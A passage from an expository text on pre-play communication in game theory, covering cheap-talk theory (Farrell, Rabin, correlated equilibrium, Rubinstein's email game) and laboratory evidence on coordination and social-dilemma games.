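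Players fail to coordinate less often when they disagree less. If each player's favourite venue were worth 1.1 instead of 2, and the other venue still 1, unlimited talk would bring them together about 95% of the time. Farrell showed that coordination is never complete while any conflict remains.

The person who gives way must also get something out of it. In the market-entry version, a firm that stays out has to be better off if its rival enters than if nobody does. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, calls this assumption crucial but unusual. It might hold if the firms also compete in another market and entering this one would raise the rival's costs there. Without such a benefit, a firm has nothing to gain by announcing that it will stay out, so both firms would say "in" every time and their messages would not help them coordinate.

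Farrell and Rabin conclude that a rigid social convention may serve people better than talk when it is unclear who controls the conversation. If the convention were that Pat chooses the venue, the couple would end up together every night, but always at the venue Pat prefers.

### The least that long talk guarantees

Farrell's limit of 1 is a case of a more general result in Rabin's *A Model of Pre-Game Communication* (1994), which covers any game in which two players know each other's payoffs and can talk for a long time. A Nash equilibrium is efficient here if no other Nash equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. Rabin shows that if the players reach an equilibrium of the game with talk, each gets at least as much as in the efficient Nash equilibrium they like least. Farrell and Rabin's intuition is that the worst a player can do is give up and say, "You choose."

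For Pat and Chris, this floor is 1. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 6, which Susan and Roberto get without talking. The stag hunt has only one efficient equilibrium, so its floor is 9, and a long conversation would be sure to lead Artemis and Calliope to hunt the stag.

Aumann disputed that last implication. The guarantee depends on assumptions about when players believe each other, and anyone persuaded by Aumann would reject those assumptions for the stag hunt. Rabin also derives lower bounds without assuming that players' beliefs match. Costa-Gomes, in *A suggested interpretation of some experimental results on preplay communication*, describes the methods used as close to rationalizability. This approach requires only that each player act sensibly on some defensible belief about the other, but it still needs an assumption about which statements a sensible player would believe.

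Rabin rejects the claim that communication always leads to a Nash equilibrium. He also rejects the weaker claim that when communication does lead to one, the equilibrium is efficient.

### Making a coin out of words

If Pat and Chris tossed a fair coin to choose between the opera and the other event, each would average 1.5. They get the same average if each picks "odd" or "even" at random, they say their words at the same moment, and they go to the opera if the words match and the other event if they don't. When Chris picks at random, the words match half the time whichever word Pat says, so Pat can't change the odds. Neither can Chris when Pat picks at random.

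Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery. The players must speak at the same time, because if Pat hears Chris's word first, Pat can match it and go to the opera every night. If they write instead, each can send a word in a sealed envelope and open the other's only after both have arrived.

The same method can produce any probability that is a fraction of whole numbers. To go to the opera one time in three, for example, the players each name 1, 2 or 3 and go if the total is divisible by three. Heller and Kuzmics (2022), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, credit the general technique to Aumann and Michael Maschler (1968).

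Farrell's model rules this out by assumption, because his players take an announcement seriously only if it names a plan and the other player's announcement fits it. So the gap between 1 and 1.5 comes entirely from what the players are prepared to treat as meaningful. Two people who had agreed to settle disputes by saying "odd" or "even" would have no reason to argue. They would first have to agree to that, however, and someone who expects to win the argument may prefer to have it. (A couple who faced the choice every week could also take turns.)

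### Recommendations that only one player hears

A public lottery can only choose among outcomes that are already equilibria, because both players know the result before they act. Aumann showed in 1974 that players can sometimes do better if each learns only part of the result. One of his examples is a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each must decide whether to yield.

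| | Lee: yield | Lee: dare |
|---|---|---|
| Kim: yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Kim: dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Kim would rather dare if Lee yields and yield if Lee dares. The game has one equilibrium in which only Kim dares and another in which only Lee does. A coin toss between these two gives each player 4.5 on average. In a third equilibrium, each player yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67. No lottery over the three equilibria gives both players more than that.

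Suppose a mediator picks one of three plans with equal probability: both drivers yield, only Kim dares, or only Lee dares. The mediator then privately tells each driver only their own part of the plan.

If the mediator tells Kim to dare, she knows that Lee will yield, so she gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. If the mediator tells her to yield, Lee is equally likely to have heard "yield" or "dare". She then expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from yielding and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from daring, so she obeys again. The same holds for Lee. Each expects (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, which is more than any equal lottery over Nash equilibria offers. (The best plan of this type pays 5.25 each. The mediator has both drivers yield half the time and each of them dare alone a quarter of the time.)

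Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, define a correlated equilibrium of a game as any Nash equilibrium of the version in which each player first receives a private signal that doesn't affect the payoffs. The signals can add outcomes beyond the original game's Nash equilibria only if they are correlated with each other.

The plan works because Kim doesn't know what Lee was told. If the mediator read both recommendations aloud, then after "both yield" each driver would see that they could get 7 instead of 6 by daring, and the plan would fail.

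A mediator can achieve this without telling any player anything in private. Lehrer and Sorin (1997) show in *One Shot Public Mediated Talk* that it is enough for each player to send the mediator a private message and for the mediator to make one public announcement, chosen by a deterministic rule. This works for any plan whose probabilities are ratios of whole numbers.

In chicken, two drivers can coordinate through a referee for rock, paper, scissors. Kim and Lee each choose a hand at random and privately tell the referee, who announces the losing hand, or the shared hand if they tie. A driver who hears their own hand yields, and a driver who hears a different one dares. Suppose Kim played rock and the referee says "rock". Either Lee also played rock and will yield, or Lee played paper and will dare, and Kim can't tell which. Each driver therefore learns only what to do, and the three plans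 (both yield, only Kim dares, only Lee dares) are equally likely.

### Replacing the mediator with talk

Kim and Lee can't do this on their own if each hears everything the other says. When the conversation ends, both have the same record of it. Each may also have tossed private coins, but given that record, Kim can't learn anything about Lee's coins from her own. Their choices are therefore independent, and each must be a best response to what that player expects, given the record, so the choices form a Nash equilibrium. Talk can determine which Nash equilibrium they play, as it does with "odd" and "even", but 14/3 remains the most that both can get. This argument assumes that the players start with no private information and can work out everything the record implies.

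Bárány (1992), in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune*, proved that four or more players who can talk privately can draw a set of linked recommendations among themselves so that each learns only their own. Every correlated equilibrium of a game with at least four players therefore corresponds to a Nash equilibrium of the game with talk added. Players who pass on messages might alter them to serve their own interests, so each player receives the same message from two others and can detect cheating if the two versions differ.

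Detecting a cheat is useful only if the others can respond. Ben-Porath (1998), in *Correlation Without Mediation*, gives conditions under which a cheap procedure before play can stand in for the mediator:

- each player gets different payoffs in at least two of the game's Nash equilibria;
- the probabilities in the correlated equilibrium are rational numbers, meaning fractions of whole numbers;
- each player expects more from the correlated equilibrium than from their worst Nash equilibrium.

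When these hold, the players can approximate the mediator's plan as closely as they like. The conditions make sense if the players punish a cheat by switching to the Nash equilibrium that is worst for the cheat. The cheat then has something to lose, and the others are willing to carry out the punishment because it is an equilibrium.

Bárány's theorem guarantees only a Nash equilibrium, which can rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out. Laclau, Vida and Āzacis (2024) show that in games with four players, a finite number of actions and no private information, talk can reproduce essentially every correlated equilibrium without such threats. The players' responses remain sensible at every stage, even after someone has deviated. Earlier work had covered games with five or more players and payoffs that are rational numbers.

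Two players can use cryptography to get around the barrier. Secure computation lets people calculate a result from their private inputs as if a trusted third party had done it. Kim and Lee could use it to work out the referee's announcement without revealing their hands. The record of their exchange may still contain enough information to reconstruct both hands, but the calculation would take too long for either of them to finish.

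Cryptographers have proved that two players can match the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium in this way, given three assumptions. The players can carry out only computations whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Secure two-party protocols must exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The equilibrium is "computational", meaning that a player with limited computing power might gain by deviating, but only by a negligible amount. If Kim breaks off the protocol because she doesn't like her recommendation, Lee can dare, which leaves Kim with a payoff of at most 2.

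Urbano Salvador and Vila (1997), in *Pre-play communication and coordination in two-player games*, announced a similar result for two-player games with rational payoffs. Neither player gains by departing from the conversation if the other follows it, and each can detect the other's departures. Their published 2002 article explicitly assumes limited computing power.

Private channels also make it easier for some players to conspire against the rest. Lepinski and colleagues (2004), in *Completely Fair SFE and Coalition-Safe Cheap Talk*, designed protocols that reach correlated-equilibrium payoffs in any game and provably give coalitions no extra power. The protocols rely on assumptions about the physical channel as well as computing power.

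All these results show that a suitable conversation exists, but not that self-interested players would find it. Kim and Lee would first have to agree on a protocol, and each might prefer one that recommends "dare" to them more often. Farrell and Rabin think ordinary cheap talk usually doesn't work like a scheme designed for a specific problem. It seems fair to treat the theorems as an upper limit on what talk can do, and Farrell's calculation as a better guide to what it does when people just announce their plans.

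### When messages may get lost

The schemes so far assume that every message arrives. Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) shows what can happen if messages sometimes don't. Kim and Lee each choose A or B. A is the right choice on most days, and B on the rest. If both make the right choice, each gets 2. A player who chooses B alone loses 3. In every other case, a player gets 0.

Only Kim can see what kind of day it is. On a B day, her computer automatically sends a message to Lee's. Each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. At the end, each player sees how many messages their own computer sent.

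Rubinstein proved that in any equilibrium where Kim chooses A on A days, they never choose B, even after a long exchange, when B seems the obvious choice.

1. On an A day, Kim's computer sends nothing and she chooses A.
2. If Lee's computer receives nothing, it is very probably an A day, so Lee chooses A.
3. Suppose Kim's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message got lost or Lee's reply did. Her message is slightly more likely to be the one that failed, because there is a reply to lose only if her message arrived. So she thinks it 50.25% likely that Lee heard nothing and will choose A. By choosing B, she would risk losing 3 to gain 2 at slightly worse than even odds, so she chooses A.
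4. Suppose Lee's computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing back. Lee now reasons about Kim as she reasoned about Lee, and chooses A.

The same reasoning applies after two messages, three, or a hundred. Making the line more reliable doesn't help, because the player left waiting for a reply always thinks it slightly more likely that their own message was lost than that the reply was. After a hundred messages, both players know that it is a B day, both know that the other knows, and so on for many more levels, but they never reach the infinitely many levels that common knowledge requires.

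The automatic confirmations cause this problem by giving Kim a reason to worry whenever one fails to arrive. Without them, the players could usually coordinate even over an unreliable line. Suppose Kim's computer can send one message and Lee's can't reply. There is then an equilibrium in which Lee chooses B after hearing from Kim, and Kim chooses B on every B day. She expects (0.99 × 2) − (0.01 × 3) = 1.95, close to the maximum of 2. Adding the confirmations destroys this equilibrium, even though the computers send only true messages.

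The game shows that a small doubt can spread through the whole exchange if each player's choice depends on the last message they received. It doesn't show that people need common knowledge before they can act together. Two people who settle on a simple rule, such as acting on the first message and ignoring the rest, can do nearly as well as if every message were certain to arrive.

### When neither knows what the other wants

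Pat knows that Chris prefers the fight, but people often talk because they don't know each other's preferences. They then have to learn what each wants as well as settle what they will do. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) showed that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has private information. For example, the informed player can reveal a little, let a jointly controlled lottery decide how the conversation continues, and then perhaps reveal more.

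The number of possible equilibria becomes very large, and Heller and Kuzmics ask which of them would survive if the players could always talk again. Two pedestrians meet face to face and must both pass on the left or both on the right to avoid a collision. For a pedestrian of type u, a number between 0 and 1, passing on the right is worth u, passing on the left is worth 1 − u, and colliding is worth 0. Each pedestrian knows only their own u. They send messages simultaneously and then choose a side.

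An equilibrium is communication-proof if, after any messages the players actually send, a further conversation could not lead them to another equilibrium that is better for at least one of them and worse for neither. Heller and Kuzmics prove that, in this game, an equilibrium passes the test exactly when it has three properties:

- the players never bump into each other;
- if both prefer the same side, they pass on that side;
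- their messages reveal which side they prefer, but not how strongly.

The equilibria vary only in what the players do when their preferences differ. The players might then always go left, always go right, or decide by a joint lottery like "odd" and "even". These equilibria are communication-proof whatever the players believe about how preferences are distributed, and more rounds of talk don't change which equilibria qualify.

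Players could do better on average if they could credibly say how much they care. Suppose there are four equally common types, with u equal to 0.1, just under 0.5, just over 0.5, and 0.9. Every communication-proof equilibrium gives the players an average payoff of 0.6. If they knew each other's types and always chose the side with the higher total payoff, they would average 0.65. They can't reach this in equilibrium by reporting their own types, because someone with a mild preference would claim a strong one.

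Heller and Kuzmics construct an equilibrium that gets part of the way, with an average of about 0.627. Players say whether their preference is strong or mild, and a strong preference overrides a mild one on the other side. If two people claim strong preferences for opposite sides, then 40% of the time they choose in a way that will probably make them collide. This risk deters people with mild preferences from exaggerating. But once both have claimed strong preferences, both would rather talk again and settle on a side than go through with a probable collision. If they can, people with mild preferences no longer have a reason to be honest, so claims about the strength of a preference are no longer believable.

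Despite this loss, the surviving equilibria are efficient in another sense, because even a planner who could see both types and dictate both choices could not make some types better off without harming others. When two people disagree about the side, any change that favours those who prefer the left hurts those who prefer the right.

One objection is that a bad equilibrium might survive because players punish anyone who proposes a better one. Heller and Kuzmics reply that two rational people would both see that this punishment hurts them, and could find a tactful way to raise the subject. They add that in a large population that learns over time, people rarely have to punish anyone, so the habit can fade until someone can safely propose a change. The second reply is more convincing, because the first assumes that the players can raise the subject without being punished for it.

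The result also depends on the kind of conflict. When some pedestrians will pass on one side whatever the other person does, only one pattern survives. If these pedestrians are three times as likely to insist on the left as on the right, everyone else who disagrees about the side must go left three times in four. The theorem also requires each player's preferred joint action to be the safer one against someone equally likely to do either, so it may fail altogether with stag-hunt preferences. Artemis prefers the stag but is safer hunting rabbits. Heller and Kuzmics give an example suggesting that, with players like her, some equilibria in which people fail to coordinate can withstand any amount of further talk.

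## Experiments with people: coordination games

Since the 1980s, economists have tested whether people in these games believe each other. In a typical experiment, about 20 students sit at separate desks or screens and play the same game for money, for ten or more rounds. They don't know who their partner is, and partners change every round, so nobody can build a reputation or take revenge on a liar. Before choosing, one or both players complete a sentence such as "I intend to choose ___", and the instructions say that they needn't do what they announce. Other groups play without messages, so the experimenter can measure the effect of the messages.

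Ellingsen and Östling (2010) point out in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* that experimenters set the money at stake, but not everything else the players care about, such as honesty or a stranger's welfare. Players also learn during a session. Someone who loses money by trusting an early partner may become cautious and then let down the next one. The choices in a session therefore depend on each other, so 100 pairings among the same 20 people provide much less evidence than 100 separate experiments would.

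### Stag hunts in three laboratories

Much of the evidence on the stag hunt comes from *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and colleagues, 1992), *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) and Charness's experiment on the order of talking and choosing. The players saw neutral labels such as A and B instead of "rabbits" and "stag". The table gives a player's own payoffs and how sure they had to be that their partner would hunt stag before doing so was the better bet.

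| Game | Both hunt rabbits | Rabbits, while partner hunts stag | Stag, while partner hunts rabbits | Both hunt stag | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game I (Cooper and colleagues; Clark and colleagues) | 800 | 800 | 0 | 1,000 | 80% |
| Game II (Clark and colleagues) | 700 | 900 | 0 | 1,000 | 87.5% |
| Game III (Clark and colleagues) | 900 | 700 | 0 | 1,000 | 75% |
| Barcelona games (Charness) | 70 | 80 | 50, 10 or 0 | 90 | 67%, 86% or 87.5% |

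Cooper and colleagues had people play Game I for 22 rounds. Charness reports that in the last 11 rounds, both players hunted stag in none of the pairs without talk, 53% of the pairs with one-way talk and 90% of the pairs with two-way talk. With one-way talk, the share had been 65% in the first 11 rounds.

A player who hunts rabbits in Game I gets 800 whatever her partner does, so she gains nothing by falsely saying she will hunt the stag. Aumann's argument concerns speakers who want to be believed even when they are lying, so it doesn't apply to this game.

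It does apply to Game II, where a player who hunts rabbits earns 900 if her partner hunts the stag and 700 otherwise. Clark and colleagues ran both games at the University of Manchester with 160 students, who played ten rounds with a new partner each time. In the sessions with talk, both players sent messages by computer. Without talk, people mostly settled on rabbits in both games. With talk, they announced the stag about equally often in both games but kept their word more often in Game I. When both players announced the stag, both hunted it 137 times out of 148 in Game I and 32 times out of 130 in Game II.

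Overall, 81% of announcements in Game II were for stag, but players chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without talk. With talk, the share of pairs in which both hunted stag rose from 5.5% to 18.5%, but the share in which one hunted stag and the other rabbits also rose, from 27% to 47%. These figures imply that the average player earned slightly less with talk, about 638 points a round compared with 649.

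This is good evidence for Aumann's view that people discount a message if the speaker would want them to believe it regardless of what the speaker plans to do. Players also need slightly more confidence in Game II than in Game I, which might explain some of the difference, but Charness found that larger differences in risk hardly mattered once people could talk.

If speakers' incentive to lie is the problem, removing it should help. In Game III, a player who hunts rabbits does better if her partner hunts rabbits too, so she has no reason to announce the stag unless she means to hunt it (the announcement is self-signaling). Clark and colleagues ran one session of this game with talk, and players kept most of their agreements, 18 of 25 to hunt stag and 21 of 22 to hunt rabbits. But only 48.5% of announcements were for the stag, and players increasingly hunted rabbits.

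Hunting rabbits together pays 900 in Game III, not much less than hunting the stag, and many players seem to have used their messages to secure that payoff. This made sense given how the others behaved, because a player who announced rabbits and then chose well could expect about 880 points, compared with about 855 after announcing the stag. Credible messages let people coordinate without ensuring that they chose the better equilibrium.

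Charness tested Aumann's argument in Barcelona and got a very different result. One player in each pair marked a slip of paper that read "I intend to play [A or B]", the experimenters passed it to the partner, and then both players chose. Of the 252 people in the experiment, 66 played this version of the stag hunt. Senders announced the stag 95% of the time, and both players hunted it in 86% of pairs. Without messages, both hunted it in 13% to 21% of pairs, depending on the payoffs. With messages, the rate was 84%, 88% and 86% when the payoff for hunting stag alone was 50, 10 and 0, respectively.

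In another version, senders chose their action before writing the message, and everyone knew this. The share of pairs in which both hunted stag fell to 38%. This was still above the 16% average without messages, but it is hard to tell whether the messages helped, because the groups differed so much. People played within groups of six, and there were only six groups. Two of them hunted stag almost throughout, two soon settled on rabbits, and two were still mixed after ten rounds.

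Aumann expected senders who planned to hunt rabbits to announce the stag anyway, and Charness's tables show that most of them did. When senders wrote their message before choosing, 19 of the 30 who hunted rabbits had announced the stag, though some may have changed their minds after writing. When they chose first, 63 of the 95 who hunted rabbits announced the stag. So about two-thirds of these senders sent false messages in both versions.

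When senders wrote their message first, 9% of them hunted rabbits, compared with 53% when they chose first. As a result, a receiver who saw the word for "stag" could be 94% sure that the sender was hunting stag if the message came first, but only 57% sure if the choice came first. Aumann was largely right about what insincere speakers say. But few people were insincere when they spoke before choosing, which fits Farrell's reply that speakers may form their intentions after they speak.

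### Why Barcelona and Manchester differ

The payoffs can't explain the difference, because Charness also ran Game II in Barcelona with one-way messages. Every sender announced the stag, and both players hunted it in 84% of pairs. The Barcelona and Manchester experiments also differed in who could speak, whether messages were on paper or on a screen, and who took part. Charness suggests that any of these might matter, and doesn't choose between them. (Writing by hand wasn't enough to make people keep their word, because hardly anyone did so in a prisoner's dilemma that Charness ran as a check.)

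It probably matters whether one player or both can talk. Ellingsen and Östling describe a later stag hunt experiment by Burton, Loomes and Sefton, in which both players hunted stag in 52% of pairs with one-way talk and 34% with two-way talk. *Communication in stag hunt games* (Agranov, 2024) reports a larger gap among 136 people recruited online. In the last five of 15 rounds, that rate was 20% without talk, 90% with one-way talk and 51% with two-way talk.

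In Manchester, both players announced the stag in 65% of the Game II pairs that could talk, and then usually broke the agreement. Contradictory messages, an obvious danger of letting both players speak, were therefore not the main problem. Two-way talk may instead give each player more to doubt, because each has to wonder whether the other meant what they said and whether the other believed them.

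In Game I, by contrast, Cooper and colleagues found that two-way talk worked better than one-way talk. This may be because players there have no reason to hide a plan to hunt rabbits. When Charness ran Game I with one-way messages, 20 of the 23 senders who hunted rabbits had said that they would. If people are this honest, a second message gives the speaker useful evidence about the listener's plan. In Game II, where players who hunt rabbits want their partners to hunt stag, the second message is much weaker evidence.

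None of this fully explains why Burton, Loomes and Sefton found only 52% with one-way talk, compared with 86% in Barcelona. People in different places may expect different things of each other, and those expectations can reinforce themselves over ten rounds. Clark and colleagues ran Games I and II in 1994 and again in 1996 with similar results, so their result was not a fluke of one session, but all their participants were at the same university.

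### When the players want different things

In the battle of the sexes, talk improves coordination far more when only one player can speak than when both can. In the 1989 experiments by Cooper and colleagues, as reported in Agranov's survey *Communication in Games*, players coordinated 48% of the time without talk, 55% with two-way talk and 95% with one-way talk. Players could also stay silent. According to Ellingsen and Östling, 27% did so when both could speak, but only 5% when one could.

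One-way talk doesn't settle every conflict, however. In a game of chicken run by Duffy and Feltovich, it raised the share of pairs that reached an equilibrium only from 48% to 53%. Speakers can also use their position to leave a costly task to others. Agranov describes an experiment on the volunteer's dilemma, in which one member of a group must do such a task and each would rather someone else did it. One person in each group of three could say whether they would volunteer. Most said they wouldn't, which prompted one of the others to do it. Groups got the task done more often, but only the speakers were better off.

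Restricting players to fixed messages may be part of the difficulty. In a version of the battle of the sexes where players didn't know how strongly their partners preferred each option, free conversation raised coordination to 85%, much higher than fixed messages did, although players still exaggerated their preferences. In a game of pure coordination, fixed messages worked as well as free conversation if they let people express both an attitude and an intention, but less well if they let people express only one.

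Agranov also changed the stag hunt so that the players' interests were less closely aligned. The total payoff from hunting stag together stayed the same, but only one player gained by moving from rabbits to stag. Both hunted stag in 2% of pairs without talk, 27% with one-way talk and 28% with two-way talk.

The players mostly did what the messages announced, even in the unequal game. With one-way talk, both players followed the message in at least 80% of pairs. But speakers proposed the stag less often in the unequal game. They proposed it in 92% of one-way messages in the equal game, compared with 48% in the unequal game when the speaker had nothing to gain and 38% when the speaker would benefit. Agranov thinks the players cared about the inequality. The speakers who stood to gain may also have expected a refusal, since they were asking their partner to take a risk for no gain.

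Each treatment had only about 20 people, so these percentages are rough. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if both players gained but one gained more, which seems closer to most real disagreements.

### Groups of nine

A stag hunt becomes harder with more players, because any one of them can spoil it for the rest. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, studied this with groups of nine. In their minimum game, each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7, and earns, in dollars:

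0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (the player's own effort).

If everyone chooses 7, each gets $1.30. If everyone chooses 1, each gets $0.70. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. But a player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 gets only $0.10. If each of the other eight players independently chooses 7 with probability q, and 1 otherwise, choosing 7 has a higher expected payoff than choosing 1 only if q⁸ is above 1/2, so q must be above about 92%.

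Around 80% of players chose 7 in the first round, whether or not they could send messages. In three of the four groups without messages, someone chose 1 immediately, and the others soon lowered their own choices. None of the four finished with a majority choosing 7.

In the groups with messages, every player announced a number before each round and saw how many players had announced each number. The messages had little effect on players' first choices but a large effect on whether they stuck with them. Six of the eight groups with messages finished with a majority choosing 7. Over eight rounds, players with messages earned an average of $7.60 out of a possible $10.40, while players without them earned $4.44.

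Two groups failed to reach the best equilibrium even with messages, and one of them fell to the worst. Many players in these groups announced 7 and chose something lower, while others announced 1 and chose it. The lowest-earning group with messages averaged $3.90, less than any group earned without them. When messages fail to coordinate a group, its members can earn less than they would without messages, as happened on average in Game II.

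Blume and Ortmann also ran a median game, in which a player's earnings depend on their own choice and the middle choice in the group, so one cautious player can't ruin the result. With messages, seven of eight groups finished with a majority choosing 7, the highest option, compared with two of eight without messages. Messages also raised the share choosing 7 in the first round from 29% to 54%. These sessions took place at a different college from the minimum game, so comparisons between the two games are less reliable than comparisons within each.

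### Reasoning a few steps ahead

Ellingsen and Östling's explanation of how talk works doesn't assume that the players reach an equilibrium. It uses a level-k model, in which people reason a few steps from a naive starting point. A level-0 player picks an action at random. A level-1 player does whatever is best against a level-0 player, a level-2 player does whatever is best against a level-1 player, and so on. Level-0 players may exist only in the imagination of level-1 players. In studies of other games, most people seem to reason at levels 1 to 3.

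Ellingsen and Östling bring talk into the model by assuming that people tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. A level-0 player doesn't understand the payoffs, so he announces what he is going to do. A level-1 player thinks he is facing a level-0 player, so he believes what he hears.

Suppose Artemis can send Calliope a message in their original stag hunt, where each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits.

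1. A level-1 Artemis thinks that Calliope will choose at random whatever she hears. At even odds rabbits are the better bet, so she hunts rabbits. Since she sees no benefit in lying, she says so.
2. A level-1 Calliope believes the message and hunts the same animal.
3. A level-2 Artemis expects Calliope to believe her, so she says "stag", hunts stag and expects 9.
4. A level-2 Calliope expects to hear "rabbits". If she hears "stag", she concludes that Artemis must be an honest level-0 player, and hunts stag too.

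Players above level 2 behave like those at level 2. So with one-way talk, both players hunt stag unless Artemis is at level 1, in which case both hunt rabbits.

If both can speak, a level-1 player plans to match the other's announcement. She doesn't yet know what it will be, so she announces either animal at random. Players at level 2 and above expect their partners to believe them, so they say "stag" and hunt stag whatever they hear. Coordination can fail only when two level-1 players meet, because each follows the other's random message.

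Let p be the share of level-1 players, with everyone else at a higher level. Both players hunt stag with probability 1 − p under one-way talk, and 1 − (3/4)p² under two-way talk. If a third of people are at level 1, these come to 67% and 92%. Average payoffs are 9 − 2p and 9 − 3p², so two-way talk also pays more as long as p is below 2/3. (Above that, two-way talk still brings more pairs to the stag, but the cost of mismatches outweighs the benefit.)

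In the battle of the sexes, a lone speaker at level 1 or above names their own favourite and a listener at level 1 or above follows, so they always coordinate when talk is one-way. This is close to the 95% coordination rate that Cooper and colleagues observed in 1989. The model also fits their 1992 results for Game I reasonably well, since two-way talk did much better than one-way talk.

But the model fits the other stag hunts badly. Under the model, two-way talk should lead at least as many pairs to hunt the stag as one-way talk, whatever the share of level-1 players. Burton, Loomes and Sefton found the reverse, and so did Agranov. The sender in one-way talk should also always tell the truth, but about two-thirds of the senders who hunted rabbits in Barcelona had announced that they would hunt the stag.

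Ellingsen and Östling stress that the model describes people playing a game for the first time, while most experimental results come from many rounds of play. The experiments are therefore a weaker test of the model, and results that match its predictions are weaker evidence for it.

In an experiment by Burton, Loomes and Sefton, people wrote down complete plans. The most common plan was to announce that they would hunt stag, and then do so only if their partner had announced it too. In the level-k model, only half of level-1 players would do this. The plan is much more common in a related model, the cognitive hierarchy, where players think their partner could be at any of the lower levels. Even a sophisticated player then has reason to listen, because the partner might be a level-0 player who means exactly what he says.

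Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström (2018) looked more directly at what people believe. In *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*, they had people play eight different two-player games once each, with one player sending a message. Messages changed both beliefs and actions, and speakers used them to deceive as well as to coordinate. Nash equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model together explained many of the patterns. The behaviour of sophisticated speakers was especially hard to reconcile with existing models, so explaining why people listen to messages may not be enough to explain which messages they send.

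Messages affected what players did even in games they could solve by ruling out actions that no sensible person would take. A player who was certain that the other was rational wouldn't need a message in such a game. But people often aren't certain, and the level-k approach helps explain why a message can reassure them.

### Talking under oath

Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, studied a game in which this kind of reassurance matters. The receiver can take a safe €9.75, which leaves the sender with €3, or rely on the sender, who then chooses between two actions. The first gives the receiver €10 and the sender €5, and the second gives the receiver €3 and the sender €4.75. The sender has no financial reason to choose the second action, but the receiver should rely on her only if he is more than 96% sure that she will choose the first.

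Participants in Paris played ten rounds, each with a different partner, and chose simultaneously. Without talk, 41.3% of pairs reached the best outcome. When one player in each pair could announce her choice, the rate was 52.7%. Before participants in a third treatment entered the laboratory, the experimenters invited them to sign a "solemn oath" to tell the truth. Signing was voluntary, and 90% signed. The share of pairs reaching the best outcome rose to 75.0%.

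The oath seems to have worked by changing how people used and interpreted messages. When participants signed it but couldn't send messages, only 35.7% of pairs reached the best outcome, no better than without it. When they could send messages, the oath raised the share of rounds in which senders sent an honest, informative message from 75.7% to 93.7%, and the share in which receivers relied on senders from 59.3% to 77.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the data without an oath came from an earlier experiment.

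Nobody lost money by breaking the oath, so the messages were still free in financial terms. But signing it may have made lying more uncomfortable, as in Sobel's model of almost-cheap talk. Jacquemet and colleagues describe the oath as a way to make talk less cheap.

Some failures to coordinate had nothing to do with distrust. When people played the same game against a computer, they knew what it would choose, yet some still took the safe option and gave up the extra 25 cents. Receivers under oath behaved much like these players.

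### Talking while learning the game

Players in all these experiments knew the payoffs before they spoke. In *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game*, Hallers-Haalboom, De Jaegher and colleagues (2025) had 127 pairs of students work out the payoffs while playing 40 rounds of an online stag hunt. Pairs hunted stag together more often as the rounds went on, but only if they could communicate.

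The pairs stayed the same throughout, so partners had time to earn each other's trust. They could also share what they had learned about the game. Some of the benefit may have come from working out together that the stag was worth hunting, as well as from promises to hunt it.

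## Experiments with people: dilemmas, played once and repeatedly

In a stag hunt, a player who expects her partner to cooperate does best by cooperating too. In a prisoner's dilemma she earns more by defecting whatever her partner does, so if she cares only about her own earnings, no message should change her choice. Charness included a dilemma in his Barcelona experiment to check whether people had cooperated in the stag hunt only because they had written that they would. In the dilemma, two cooperators earned 90 each and two defectors 70 each, while a lone defector earned 120 and the other player got 10.

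People behaved almost exactly as selfish players should. Senders announced cooperation 79% of the time. Charness reports that 12% of senders and 10% of receivers cooperated after such a message, though the counts in his table give 10% and 8%. Receivers seem to have ignored the messages. They cooperated 6 times out of 71 when the sender had announced cooperation, and 3 times out of 19 when the sender had announced defection. The rate of false messages hardly changed over the ten rounds.

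### Most experiments find more cooperation

Psychologists and economists have run hundreds of experiments on social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. In a 1995 meta-analysis of about 35 years of this work, David Sally found that people cooperated significantly more when they could communicate.

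Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates and put the average effect of communication on cooperation at d = 1.01, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average person who could talk would cooperate more than about 84% of those who couldn't. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but 0.46 for written messages. Communication increased cooperation more in larger groups.

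A later and larger review of six decades of experiments, *Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), found a smaller effect. The average effect of communication was 0.46, from 191 estimates in 76 studies (reported in the supplement). This is less than half of Balliet's overall figure and the same as his figure for written messages. Newer experiments may rely more on computer messages, but that is a guess. The review still concluded that communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments) raised cooperation more than any other feature it studied.

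The effect also varies a lot around this average. Jin and colleagues estimate that in a new study it could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.69 and 1.62, so it wouldn't be very surprising if talk did nothing in an experiment, or even some harm. Whether talk goes both ways seems to matter too. In their comparison across studies, people cooperated more with two-way talk than with one-way talk, and cooperation rates with one-way talk were hard to distinguish from those with no talk. Studies differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a direct test. Still, Charness's experiment used one-way talk, in which senders could only mark a letter on a slip of paper and receivers couldn't reply.

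One might also blame the payoffs in Charness's game, which made trust expensive. Jin and colleagues measure how far the players' interests agree with an index:

(both cooperate − both defect) / (lone defector − lone cooperator).

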